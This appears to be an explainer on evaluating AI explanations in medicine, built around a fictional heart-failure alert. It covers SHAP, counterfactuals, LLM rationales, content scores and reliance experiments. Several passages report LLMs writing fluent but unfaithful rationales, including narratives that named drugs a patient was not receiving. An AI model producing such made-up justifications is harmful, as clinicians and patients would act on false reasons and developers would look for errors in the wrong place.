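# Evaluating AI explanations with clinicians and patients: human studies, interactive explanations and the limits of content scores

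## AI explanations in health care and who reads them

Hospitals, device makers and app developers use machine-learning models to estimate patients' risk, read scans and flag people whose condition may be getting worse. Many of these models are so complex that even their builders cannot trace how an input led to an output. An AI explanation is information that a system displays with an output to tell the reader why it produced that output. The field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, Herrera (2025) calls a system explainable for a particular audience if it gives that audience details or reasons that make its workings clear.

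In medicine, the main audiences for AI explanations are clinicians, the developers who maintain the system, and patients and the public. They differ in their training and, more importantly, in the decisions they have to make.

### One alert, three readers

Mrs K., a fictional patient, is 71 and has chronic heart failure, which means her heart pumps too weakly to meet her body's needs. She is at risk of decompensation, in which fluid builds up over days until she cannot breathe properly and has to go to hospital. A connected scale and a wristband send her weight, night-time heart rate, step count and sleep data to a model, which estimates her risk of decompensation within 14 days. On Tuesday morning the estimate is 78%, up from 31% a week earlier and above the 67% threshold at which the system raises an alert.

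The details are close to real systems. The review *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* lists the same four measurements among those that home monitors use in heart failure. The threshold comes from a German prototype that Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed to cardiologists. That prototype also triggers an alert by default when the score is above 67%, and clinicians can move the threshold if they get too many alarms.

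Mrs K.'s cardiologist reads this:

> Risk of decompensation within 14 days: 78% (31% a week ago). Main contributors: weight up 2.4 kg in five days; night-time heart rate up from 62 to 74; daily steps down by half. No blood results in the past month.

The cardiologist has to decide whether to change the medication, order blood tests, bring the appointment forward, send Mrs K. to hospital, or do nothing yet.

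The developer on call reads this:

> Model 3.1 gave an output of 0.78, compared with an average of 0.30. Weight contributed +0.22 to the difference, night heart rate +0.15, steps +0.09 and sleep +0.02. A new scale was paired on Friday. Heart rate was missing for one night and was filled in with the previous value.

The developer has to decide whether the model or its data are faulty. The new scale is suspect, because the weight gain began around the time Mrs K. started using it.

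Mrs K. reads this:

> Your weight and your night-time heart rate have gone up since last Thursday. This can happen when fluid builds up in the body. It can also have a harmless cause. Please call your heart-failure nurse today. If you are struggling to breathe, call an ambulance now.

She has to decide whether to wait, phone the nurse or call an ambulance.

None of these texts would suit another reader. Hatherley (2025) argues in *Data over dialogue* that an explanation simple enough for patients is of little use to a practitioner. Mamun, Novak and Salwei observe in *Beyond Algorithms* that an account of how the algorithm works may help developers but often fails clinicians, patients and caregivers in real clinical situations.

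Some implanted cardiac devices made by Boston Scientific combine readings from five sensors into the HeartLogic Index, a single number used for heart-failure alerts. Clinicians start to worry when the index passes 16. The threshold then drops to 6, so the patient counts as recovered only when the index has come well down. This rule was meant for cardiologists. In *Testing a Novel Design Framework for Patient-Facing Machine Learning–Based Predictions*, Reading Turchioe, Bang and colleagues (2025) showed the index in a prototype app to 20 patients with such implants. Many could not work out why the threshold had changed, and some found the change stressful.

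### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction. The best-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a rule from game theory in which an input's share is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed to the model. The shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output. In the developer's text above, the four contributions bring the output from an average of 0.30 to 0.78. SHAP results usually appear as a bar chart. The shares describe the model, not the patient's body. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) write in their editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an attribution does not by itself identify a causal mechanism or an effective treatment. If Mrs K. went back to her old scale, the risk estimate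 might fall without any improvement in her heart.

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the prediction. For Mrs K. it might read, "Had your weight risen by 0.8 kg instead of 2.4 kg, the estimate would have been 60% and there would have been no alert." This is appealing because it looks like advice, but that also makes it dangerous. A counterfactual method searches for a small change that moves the model's output, and unless the developer restricts the search, it can return a change that no doctor could or should make. One cardiologist whom Haas and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong step, and that another scenario contained a sodium level incompatible with life.

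A system can also show similar cases: past patients whose readings resembled Mrs K.'s, and what happened to them. This format feels natural to doctors, who routinely reason from precedent, but its usefulness depends heavily on how the system picks the cases. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested a version for skin photographs that retrieved only images with the same diagnosis as the AI's prediction. A display built this way would leave out similar cases that turned out differently, such as patients who gained two kilos like Mrs K. but stayed well.

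Heat maps need an image, which a scale and a wristband do not supply. Suppose the cardiologist orders a chest X-ray and a second model reads it. The heat map colours the regions that weighed most in that model's output, perhaps the lower lungs, where fluid tends to collect. It shows where the influential pixels are, but the reader has to guess what the model picked up there. Researchers have applied the same techniques to electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, but *Associations between echocardiographic traits and artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography predictions of heart failure* describes the techniques as having limited reliability and giving little insight into cardiac function. For tissue slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) concludes that a heat map may support a clinical justification but cannot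 alone justify action on a patient.

Finally, a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text, can write the explanation. It may turn the attributions into sentences, or it may receive the patient's data and the prediction and write a rationale that fits. The reader usually cannot tell which method was used. Xu and colleagues had a classifier judge photographs of moles and used a separate LLM that can process images to explain the classifications. In one case the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the LLM's text matched the mole's features to the textbook signs of melanoma, including an asymmetrical shape.

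Experiments often compare these explanation formats with a prediction and confidence level alone. This comparison matters because an alert can change what people do even without an explanation.

### How the model computed it, and whether it is medically right

If the new scale reads two kilos too heavy, it is still true that weight added 22 points to the model's 78% estimate, but false that fluid is building up. The reverse can also happen. Mrs K. may really be retaining fluid, and an LLM may explain the alert with a medically sound paragraph about fluid retention, when the alert in fact came from the missing night of heart-rate data. That paragraph would be wrong about what triggered the alert.

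An explanation of a model's computation has high fidelity if it accurately reflects what the model did. Herrera calls this property faithfulness and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is whether the audience finds the explanation understandable and convincing. Medical reasons are different from explanations of the computation because they concern the patient, and clinicians check them against examination, tests and clinical knowledge. Hatherley argues that the attention to explanation in medical AI has led researchers to neglect justification. In Hatherley's example, a physician who disagrees with an eye-disease model's diagnosis has little reason to change their mind, even if the highlighted image regions look relevant.

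When an LLM writes the explanation, it is easy to mistake agreement with medical knowledge for an accurate account of how the model works. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) proposes a system that looks up passages in a medical knowledge base and feeds them to the LLM, so that its explanations follow established guidelines. The paper gives the example of a model that may have learned a blood-pressure cut-off different from the accepted one, which confuses clinicians. But a clinician may need to know about that difference, and an explanation based on the guideline could hide it. Expert grading does not solve this problem because, as Stan and colleagues note, a high rating from clinicians for an LLM's reasoning is not evidence that the reasoning reveals the model's internal computation.

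The developer mostly needs to know how the model computed the alert, and Mrs K. mostly needs medical reasons and something she can do. The cardiologist needs both explanations, because comparing them helps catch mistakes. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes this use of attributions in intensive care, where they may help a clinician judge whether a model is responding to plausible physiology or to an artifact, though they do not establish causes. A cardiologist who sees that the alert depends mostly on Mrs K.'s weight can phone her and ask about the scale.

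### Fixed display, dashboard, conversation

Any of these explanations can be fixed or interactive. A fixed explanation stays the same whatever the reader does. As a working definition, *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation interactive when the user's actions can change which model or explanation the system shows, compares or tests. A SHAP chart on paper is therefore fixed, but the same chart is interactive if the cardiologist can click through to another patient.

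An explorable dashboard shows several explanation methods on one screen. The cardiologist could set Mrs K.'s weight back to last week's value, see the estimate change, and then open the counterfactuals. But the user must know which view to use for which clinical question, and people without training in machine learning often do not.

With a conversational assistant, a cardiologist can type a question in ordinary words, for instance whether an alert would have gone off without Friday's weight reading. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes an assistant of this kind for a model that predicts heart disease from 13 routine clinical variables. An LLM reads the question and selects from twenty predefined functions, such as "compute the SHAP values for this patient" or "find counterfactuals". The hospital's side of the system then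 runs the function and shows the result in a fixed template. The LLM never receives the result, so it cannot misreport it, and the patient's record is not shared with the LLM provider.

Most medical chatbots do not work this way, which affects what they can explain. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) points out that an LLM can produce plausible rationales on demand, and that even when it sits on top of an explainable model, its text may hide how a change in the input affects the output. A chatbot that discusses Mrs K.'s alert without running the model again may offer good medical conversation, but it has not examined how the model produced the alert.

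### Three levels of evaluation

How would anyone know whether one of these explanations is any good? In 2017 many researchers relied on their own sense of what looked understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, called this "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed a division of evaluation methods that the field still uses:

- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher computes a measure from the explanation itself, such as how few inputs it mentions or how well it matches the model. For Mrs K.'s alert one could delete the weight reading and check whether the estimate drops as the attribution implies.
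- Human-grounded evaluation puts lay people on a simplified task. Volunteers might see Mrs K.'s readings and the explanation and guess what the model predicted, or say what would have to change for the alert to disappear.
- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task: heart-failure cardiologists deciding what to do about alerts. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, namely how well an explanation written by a human helps with the same task.

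Computed measures are inexpensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly for kinds of model that have already passed tests with people, for methods too immature to test, and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. Their validity therefore depends on evidence from studies with people. For example, a score for shortness is not evidence that an explanation helps cardiologists unless someone has shown that shorter explanations help them.

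The scheme fits patients less well. It treats lay people as cheaper substitutes for experts, but they are the real users when an explanation is for the public. The two levels of evaluation that involve people then differ mostly in the task. Even so, a healthy volunteer imagining an alert is in a very different position from Mrs K. reading one about her own heart.

Testing with people remained rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and identified 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) as having evaluated an explanation with people. That figure is probably much too low. The search caught only papers whose title or abstract used phrases like "user evaluation", so a paper reporting "a study with 30 nurses" could be missed. Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from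 leading conferences in which one in five had tested with actual users. For cardiology, Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations at all and 11% drew on feedback from health professionals. Between a tenth and a fifth seems a fairer estimate, though that is still a small minority.

Cost explains part of this, and regulation may explain some of the rest. Haas and colleagues wanted to run an application-grounded study but had no deployed system to run it on, so they settled for interviews about a prototype. A system generally has to be certified as a medical device before it can be tested in live practice, and the certifying bodies expect evidence of transparency beforehand.

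### Two claims that often travel together

Researchers who want better explanations tend to ask developers both to test explanations on the people who use them and to make them interactive. According to Stan and colleagues, testing involves naming the user, the task and the decision, keeping the AI's predictions the same, and comparing how people perform with and without the explanation, including whether they accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Testing provides evidence, while interactivity is a design feature that may or may not help.

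The argument for interactive explanations began as theory. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) drew on research into how people explain things to one another and concluded that in many situations an AI's explanation would have to be interactive too. Much of the later support consists of stated preferences. *ReasonX* (2026) cites interviews in which practitioners preferred interactive explanations to static ones, and Mamun and colleagues report that patients prefer explanation through conversation. But people can enjoy questioning a system and still accept its errors. According to *Explanation Navigator* (2026), researchers have paid less attention to whether users misunderstand the explanations, or whether a conversation can correct those misunderstandings.

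Testing may also show that a display works better without interactivity, or without any explanation. In the skin-disease experiments by Xu and colleagues, primary care doctors improved most when they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. A company that tries four displays on cardiologists and ships the plainest one has met the demand for testing without building anything interactive, while a company that gives patients a chatbot and never watches one of them use it has not met that demand.

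The case for interactive explanations needs user tests, though such tests can be worthwhile even if interactivity turns out not to help. The most direct test would give some people a fixed explanation and others an interactive one, using the same model and explanation methods, and count the good decisions in each group. Barbu and colleagues held the model and methods constant, but they compared a conversation with a dashboard. Both are interactive, so their study cannot show whether either does better than a static chart.

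## Scores that judge an explanation without a reader

Researchers who have no clinicians or patients to test explanations with usually use content scores, the measures computed in functionally-grounded evaluation. Mrs K.'s alert illustrates how the common scores work.

### Adding up to the prediction

SHAP's shares, added to the model's average output (the base value), must equal the prediction, as Mrs K.'s do: 0.30 + 0.22 + 0.15 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.78. Researchers call this property completeness. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, turn it into a score by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference they should account for, here 0.78 − 0.30 = 0.48:

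completeness = 1 − |sum of attributions − difference to explain| ÷ |difference to explain|

SHAP scores 1.00 for Mrs K. A cruder method whose shares came to only 0.44 would score 1 − 0.04 ÷ 0.48, or 0.92.

An explanation can easily get a perfect score and still be wrong. If a bug swaps the shares of weight and sleep, the shares still add up to 0.48 and the score stays at 1.00. The developer then inspects the wristband while the new scale keeps giving wrong readings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with completeness built in pass this test trivially.

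Fidelity scores often measure how closely the model's output can be reconstructed from the explanation. In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) scored fidelity as one minus the gap between the model's probability and the reconstructed one. They explained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on four public health datasets covering caesarean sections, diabetic retinopathy, breast cancer and early diabetes. SHAP scored 1.000 on all four, which Qureshi and colleagues treat as a mathematical property of SHAP on tree models and not as evidence that SHAP is better. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one patient, scored between 0.79 and 0.89. On the retinopathy data, which had two classes, LIME's weighted sum put patients in the same class as the model only 54% of the time.

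### Taking inputs away

Deleting the weight reading tests one share, and the developer can test the others in the same way. Suppose the developer withholds Mrs K.'s readings, fills each gap with values from other patients and averages the results. These invented figures are consistent with the SHAP shares:

| Reading | SHAP share | Estimate without this reading | Estimate with only this reading |
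|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Night heart rate | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Steps | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Sleep | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.32 |

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the estimate when the developer removes the inputs named in the explanation, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the shortfall when only those inputs remain, so lower is better. These measures rank two one-input explanations of the alert, "weight" and "night heart rate", differently. Removing weight lowers the estimate by 0.19 and removing heart rate lowers it by 0.23, so heart rate scores better on comprehensiveness. Weight alone leaves a shortfall of 0.28 and heart rate alone leaves 0.46, so weight scores better on sufficiency. The rankings differ because heart rate has little effect on this model's estimate by itself but a large effect in combination with a falling step count.

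A third measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the change that actually occurs, taken over many alterations of the input. For example, SHAP predicts a drop of 0.15 without heart rate, but the real drop is 0.23. An explanation that listed the four real drops (0.19, 0.23, 0.12 and 0.02) would make no error on these four tests. But its shares add up to 0.56 instead of 0.48, so its completeness is 0.83, which is worse than SHAP's. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes a related measure, the Faithfulness Estimate, which runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how well the attributions agree with the real changes. Computed as a correlation, it is 0.86 for Mrs K.'s SHAP shares.

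These conflicts can arise beyond this one fictional patient. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They do not name a correct measure. In their view, an explanation such as "weight" could mean that the alert depends on the weight reading or that the reading is enough to produce a high estimate, and different measures test different claims. The choice of measure should therefore depend on how the explanation will be used. A cardiologist who suspects the scale is faulty needs to know what would happen to the alert without the weight reading, which is what comprehensiveness measures.

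How the developer fills the gap also matters. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) developed an explanation method for models that use intensive-care records. They tried deleting the reading, replacing it with a typical value, and replacing it with the same patient's nearest reading in time. They relied mainly on the last option because it looks most like a real record. For Mrs K. it would mislead, because Monday's weight is almost as high as Tuesday's. The swap would hardly change the estimate, so weight would look unimportant.

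### Stability, length, agreement and reading level

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If Mrs K. weighed 100 grams more, the reasons for her alert should stay much the same. Qureshi and colleagues added small random noise to each patient's data and summed the changes in the attributions. The totals were 0.04 to 0.07 for LIME and at most 0.013 for SHAP. They caution that they also added noise to coded fields, where a slightly different number may not correspond to any possible patient. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how stable the explanations would be under changes that could happen in a real body.

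To measure simplicity, Qureshi and colleagues count the inputs whose share exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest share. Mrs K.'s explanation has three inputs at a cut-off of one tenth, because sleep's share (0.02) is just below the threshold of 0.022, and four at one twentieth. On the breast-cancer data, the average SHAP explanation had 14 inputs at a cut-off of one tenth and 25 at one hundredth. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) describes low complexity as a common stand-in for how easily a person can understand an explanation.

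An explanation can do well on both measures and still be worthless. Qureshi and colleagues also tested TabNet, a neural network that selects inputs as it goes and so supplies its own explanation. On the breast-cancer data, TabNet's explanations were the shortest at the one-tenth cut-off, with about six inputs, and noise hardly changed them. But TabNet classified only 43% of cases correctly, while random guessing would get about half right.

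Researchers also check whether two methods rank the inputs alike. Qureshi and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to explain the same random forest. The correlation between the two methods' rankings of the top inputs ranged from 0.66 on the early-diabetes data to 0.08 on the retinopathy data, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. When the correlation is as low as 0.08, the reasons a doctor reads depend mostly on which method the developer picked. High agreement doesn't prove that the rankings are right, because two methods can share a flaw.

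Readability formulas use no information about the model. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs, is 0.39 times the average number of words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the average number of syllables per word, minus 15.59. Mrs K.'s message has 46 words, five sentences and 59 syllables, which puts it at about grade 3, a good level for a message to the public. But the grade would be the same if a software fault changed "have gone up" to "have gone down".

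### Ratings by experts and by language models

None of these formulas measures whether an explanation makes medical sense, so researchers ask clinicians or an LLM to grade explanations. The raters do not have to treat anyone based on the explanations.

Yeo and colleagues did both, using a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. For each of 50 patients, an LLM wrote two explanations. One used clinical concepts, such as worsening kidney injury, that their new method had found in the model. The other used single readings that a standard attribution method had picked out. Four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared the two. By majority vote, they judged the reasoning about clinical concepts better in the concept version for 39 patients and in the other version for 4, with 7 ties.

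The specialists agreed about the same patient only about as often as chance would predict. Yeo and colleagues measured this with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.04 for clinical reasoning, 0.18 for usefulness in deciding what to do next, and −0.06 for faithfulness to the source analysis. Some of this low agreement is an artefact. One specialist called 45 of the 50 faithfulness comparisons a tie, while another called none a tie. Kappa also comes out low when everyone mostly favours the same side, because the agreement expected by chance is then high. When two specialists both picked a winner on clinical reasoning, they picked the same one 68% of the time. The panel therefore supports the claim that specialists generally liked the concept version more, but its judgement on any one patient is unreliable.

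A follow-up with an LLM judge showed that much of the concept version's advantage came from wording, which may be what the raters were responding to. With the concept names included, the judge preferred the concept version 33 to 15. Without the names, the result was 24 to 23. When an LLM first grouped the standard method's readings into its own concepts, the standard method won 39 to 11. Yeo and colleagues warn that an LLM with good clinical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source.

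LLM judges have become common in medical research. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies that used them. The researcher gives the judge a text and a list of criteria, and the judge returns a score, a label or a preference between two texts. A judge may favour an answer because it comes first, is longer or more fluent, or was written by a related model. To counter these well-known biases, researchers can shuffle the order, hide the source and use several judges. Li and colleagues report that agreement with experts is often moderate to strong but varies widely between tasks.

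Using several LLM judges may be little better than using one strict judge. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four LLM judges and two independent clinicians assess 50 outputs of medical AI systems. The outputs were not explanations, but the method is the same. Agreement with the stricter clinician ranged from a kappa of 0.26 to 0.56, depending on the judge and on how the researchers combined the votes. GPT-5.5 alone passed 17 outputs that this clinician had failed. Requiring all four judges to approve roughly halved that number, but a single stricter judge did about as well. The paper also notes that four judges can agree with one another and still be wrong.

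The NEURON study depends entirely on such a judge. Chandrasekaran and colleagues predicted which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital, explained the predictions with SHAP, and had an LLM write a narrative from the SHAP results, the patient's notes and a small library of clinical facts. SHAP scored a perfect 1.000 on completeness. On "sensemaking", meaning whether the explanation helps a clinician form a coherent picture, SHAP scored 0.270 and the narrative 0.793. Averaged over four such criteria, SHAP scored 0.558 and the narrative 0.807.

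Chandrasekaran and colleagues call these criteria "human-aligned", but all the ratings came from gpt-oss:20b, an LLM small enough to run on a local computer. Each average came from 30 repeated runs on the same patient data, so the narrow confidence intervals do not show how the scores would vary between patients or doctors. The comparison was also uneven because the narrative drew on clinical notes, which SHAP never uses. On faithfulness, the only criterion that concerned the model being explained, the scores were almost equal, at 0.753 for SHAP and 0.761 for the narrative. The study shows that an LLM rated prose with clinical context above a list of SHAP values. Clinicians may well do the same, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to ask them.

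### An audit against human readers

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether content scores predict what people think of an explanation. It used Shapley values, the idea underlying SHAP. To compute one, a developer must decide how to represent a missing input, which can be set to zero, set to the average, or drawn from other people's data. The study compared eight variants that differ only in this decision, all shown in the same display. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases involving possible fraud, credit risk, income and maternal health risk. In some reviews they saw the model's score without an explanation.

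No variant reliably made decisions more accurate. Worryingly, three still raised the odds of greater confidence by about half compared with no explanation.

The content scores did not predict which explanations people found clear. The variant that set missing inputs to zero did best on a deletion test, which measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as inputs are removed in order of importance, but readers found it the least clear. The variant with the most concentrated attributions did best on the reverse test, in which inputs are returned one by one, and readers also found it confusing. The variant they rated clearest had unremarkable scores. Across individual cases, no score was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and simpler explanations were associated with lower confidence.

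The audit is good evidence that these scores are poor stand-ins for clarity. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, which did not differ reliably between the variants, so the scores had no difference to predict. All eight variants were also reasonable versions of one method, so a score that cannot separate them might still detect a broken explanation. The display may explain part of the mismatch too. Readers saw only the four largest attributions, but the fraud data had 54 inputs, so the scores reflected many numbers that no reader saw. The audit supports the report's claim that explanations should be tested on people, but it provides no evidence on its claim about interactive explanations, because the display was the same throughout.

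### What the reader adds

More generally, such results are to be expected because a content score depends on the explanation and the model, while a decision also depends on the person who makes it.

Two cardiologists might read the same text about Mrs K. One has just examined her, heard fluid in her lungs and decided to raise her medication, so the explanation changes nothing. The other has two minutes between appointments and no opinion yet, and decides from the three contributors alone. If the new scale is faulty, the second cardiologist may treat fluid that is not there. The explanation has the same scores for completeness, stability and reading level in both cases, and they would be the same whether the alert was right or wrong.

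The argument is stronger when audiences differ. The developer's text and Mrs K.'s message each suit only their own reader. Any single score that ranks one text above the other is therefore wrong for one reader, and a tie is wrong for both. The dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that audiences also differ in this way outside invented examples.

It would be sensible to score explanations separately for each audience, with reading level counting heavily for patients and infidelity for developers, but each score and its weight would still need checking against real decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that some projects aim at users' trust, some at debugging and some at accountability to regulators, and that the field has not settled whom explanations are for or how to measure their success.

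### Why the scores are still worth computing

This argument rules out a universal measure of usefulness. It does not make the scores useless, since some faults are bad for every reader.

These scores cost less than studies with readers. Mrs K.'s developer could rerun the removal tests every night and after every model update, more often than any hospital could assemble a panel of cardiologists. Another team could also repeat the tests exactly.

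Automatic checks can also catch invented reasons. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues had a smaller LLM write the narratives, it wrote in some of them that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when the patient was receiving neither. A program that compares each drug in the text with the medication record would catch this immediately, but a tired doctor might miss it because both drugs are plausible in acute heart failure.

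The most important defence of these scores is that tests with people can also mislead. Suppose cardiologists working alone make the right decision in 80 of 100 test cases and the AI is right in 90. An LLM adds explanations so convincing that the cardiologists always follow the AI. They now get 90 right, and the study shows a clear benefit, even if the LLM made up every reason. If a hospital then hands out a batch of faulty scales, the AI's alerts will be wrong, but the explanations will still mention fluid and nothing in them will point to the weight readings. Shanklin and colleagues describe both harms: clinicians may rely on a diagnosis for the wrong reasons, and developers may look for an error in the wrong place. A study with enough wrong AI advice would expose the first problem, but many studies contain little. A removal test would have cast doubt on the explanations before any doctor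 saw them.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues still recommend the scores for debugging, even though their audit is the strongest evidence against them. It makes sense to use the scores to filter explanations before testing them with people, and to choose a removal test that fits the reader's question. LIME's 54% on the retinopathy data is reason enough not to show its explanations to an eye doctor, but we can't assume from SHAP's 1.000 on the same data that an eye doctor would decide better with SHAP's explanations.

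## What a human study measures

To find out whether SHAP's explanations help eye doctors make better decisions, a researcher has to compare the doctors' decisions with and without them. In the usual experiment, the participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice, 20 of which used this sequence.

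### Answer, see the advice, answer again

For alerts like Mrs K.'s, the experiment could run as follows.

1. The researcher collects the records of past patients, for whom the hospital already knows who decompensated within 14 days and who did not.
2. A cardiologist reads one patient's measurements without any AI output, predicts whether the patient will decompensate, and says how sure they are.
3. The screen shows the AI's prediction. Half of the cardiologists, picked at random, also see an explanation.
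4. The cardiologist predicts again, gives their confidence again, and moves on to the next patient.

The researcher has to choose cases that include some patients the AI is wrong about. If the cardiologists who saw explanations respond to the AI's advice differently from those who saw only the prediction, the explanations probably caused the difference.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this design with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on about 86% of reviews, but the researchers chose each person's 16 reviews so that it was wrong on eight. Including more errors makes each participant's results more precise. If a participant sees 20 cases from an AI that errs 10% of the time, only two will be errors, and a rate computed from two errors can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. But because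 the AI was right only half the time during the experiment, participants' final accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy in practice. Some participants may also notice the errors and become warier than they would be with the real system.

A person's first answer, given before they see the AI's, shows what they would have done without it. If a doctor misses a cancer that the AI also missed, the final answer alone doesn't show whether the doctor changed a correct diagnosis because of the AI or would have missed the cancer anyway.

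### Two interfaces that both score 89%

The simplest measures of reliance use only the advice and the final answer:

over-reliance = wrong AI answers the person accepts ÷ all wrong AI answers

under-reliance = right AI answers the person rejects ÷ all right AI answers

Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and two groups of cardiologists work through all of them with different interfaces.

| | Right when the AI is right (90 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (10 cases) | Total right | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
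|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface A | 81 | 8 | 89 | 10% | 20% |
| Interface B | 86 | 3 | 89 | 4% | 70% |

Both groups score 89%, but A's users avoid 80% of the AI's errors and B's users only 30%. Schoeffer et al. argue more generally, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, that two changes to a system can raise accuracy by the same amount even if one makes people follow the AI more and the other makes them follow it less.

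Which interface is better depends on how often the AI will be wrong once the hospital uses it. If the rates in the table stay the same and the AI's accuracy rises to 98%, B's users get 94 cases right and A's get 90. If a batch of faulty scales lowers the AI's accuracy to 70%, A's users still get 87 right and B's get 76. A hospital that knows only the 89% cannot predict either result. It may also care more about a missed decompensation than an unnecessary phone call, but total accuracy counts them equally.

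A combined reliance score can hide the difference between following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants did not override wrong advice more often.

### Using the first answer

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that also use the first answer:

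relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each. Suppose that both groups, working alone, were right in 70 of the 90 cases the AI gets right and in 9 of the 10 it gets wrong, and that people change their answer only when the AI disagrees with them. A's users then corrected 11 of their 20 mistakes in the cases the AI gets right (0.55) and kept 8 of their 9 right answers in the cases it gets wrong (0.89). B's users corrected 16 of 20 (0.80) and kept 3 of 9 (0.33).

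These measures leave out cases in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The simpler rates include them. B's users accepted seven wrong AI answers, but they had already given one of those answers before they saw the advice, so the advice led them to change six right answers to wrong ones.

Neither group beats the AI alone, which is right in 90 cases. A's users correct 8 of the AI's errors but reject right advice in 9 cases, and 90 + 8 − 9 = 89. B's users correct 3 errors and reject right advice in 4 cases, which also gives 89. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people with the AI do better than either the people or the AI alone, and both interfaces fail that standard. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the more common definition, which judges case by case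 whether people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. It adds that the literature has not settled what the term means. A's users would do fairly well on the case-by-case definition, so a reader needs to know which definition each study used before comparing their conclusions.

Reporting only one of the relative measures can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style*, a 2024 experiment, found that explanations containing examples led people to correct more of their mistakes than explanations listing features did, but also to abandon more right answers than people who saw no explanation. Relative self-reliance also needs more data than one might expect, because it counts only cases where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. In the invented study, that is 9 cases in 100.

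### Confidence, comprehension and questionnaires

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. To measure it, the researcher groups a person's answers by stated confidence and compares each group with its success rate:

calibration error = sum over confidence levels of (share of answers at that level × gap between confidence and share right)

Suppose a cardiologist is "90% sure" in 40 cases and right in 28 of them, or 70%. In the other 60 cases the cardiologist is "60% sure" and right in 36, or 60%. The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08, all of it from overconfidence in the cases that felt easy. A cardiologist who said "64% sure" every time would have no calibration error, since 64 of the 100 answers are right, but nobody could use that confidence to tell which answers were more likely to be right. Calculating calibration error also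 requires confidence as a percentage. Many experiments, including the one with hotel reviews, use a seven-point scale, which can show that people became surer but not whether they became too sure.

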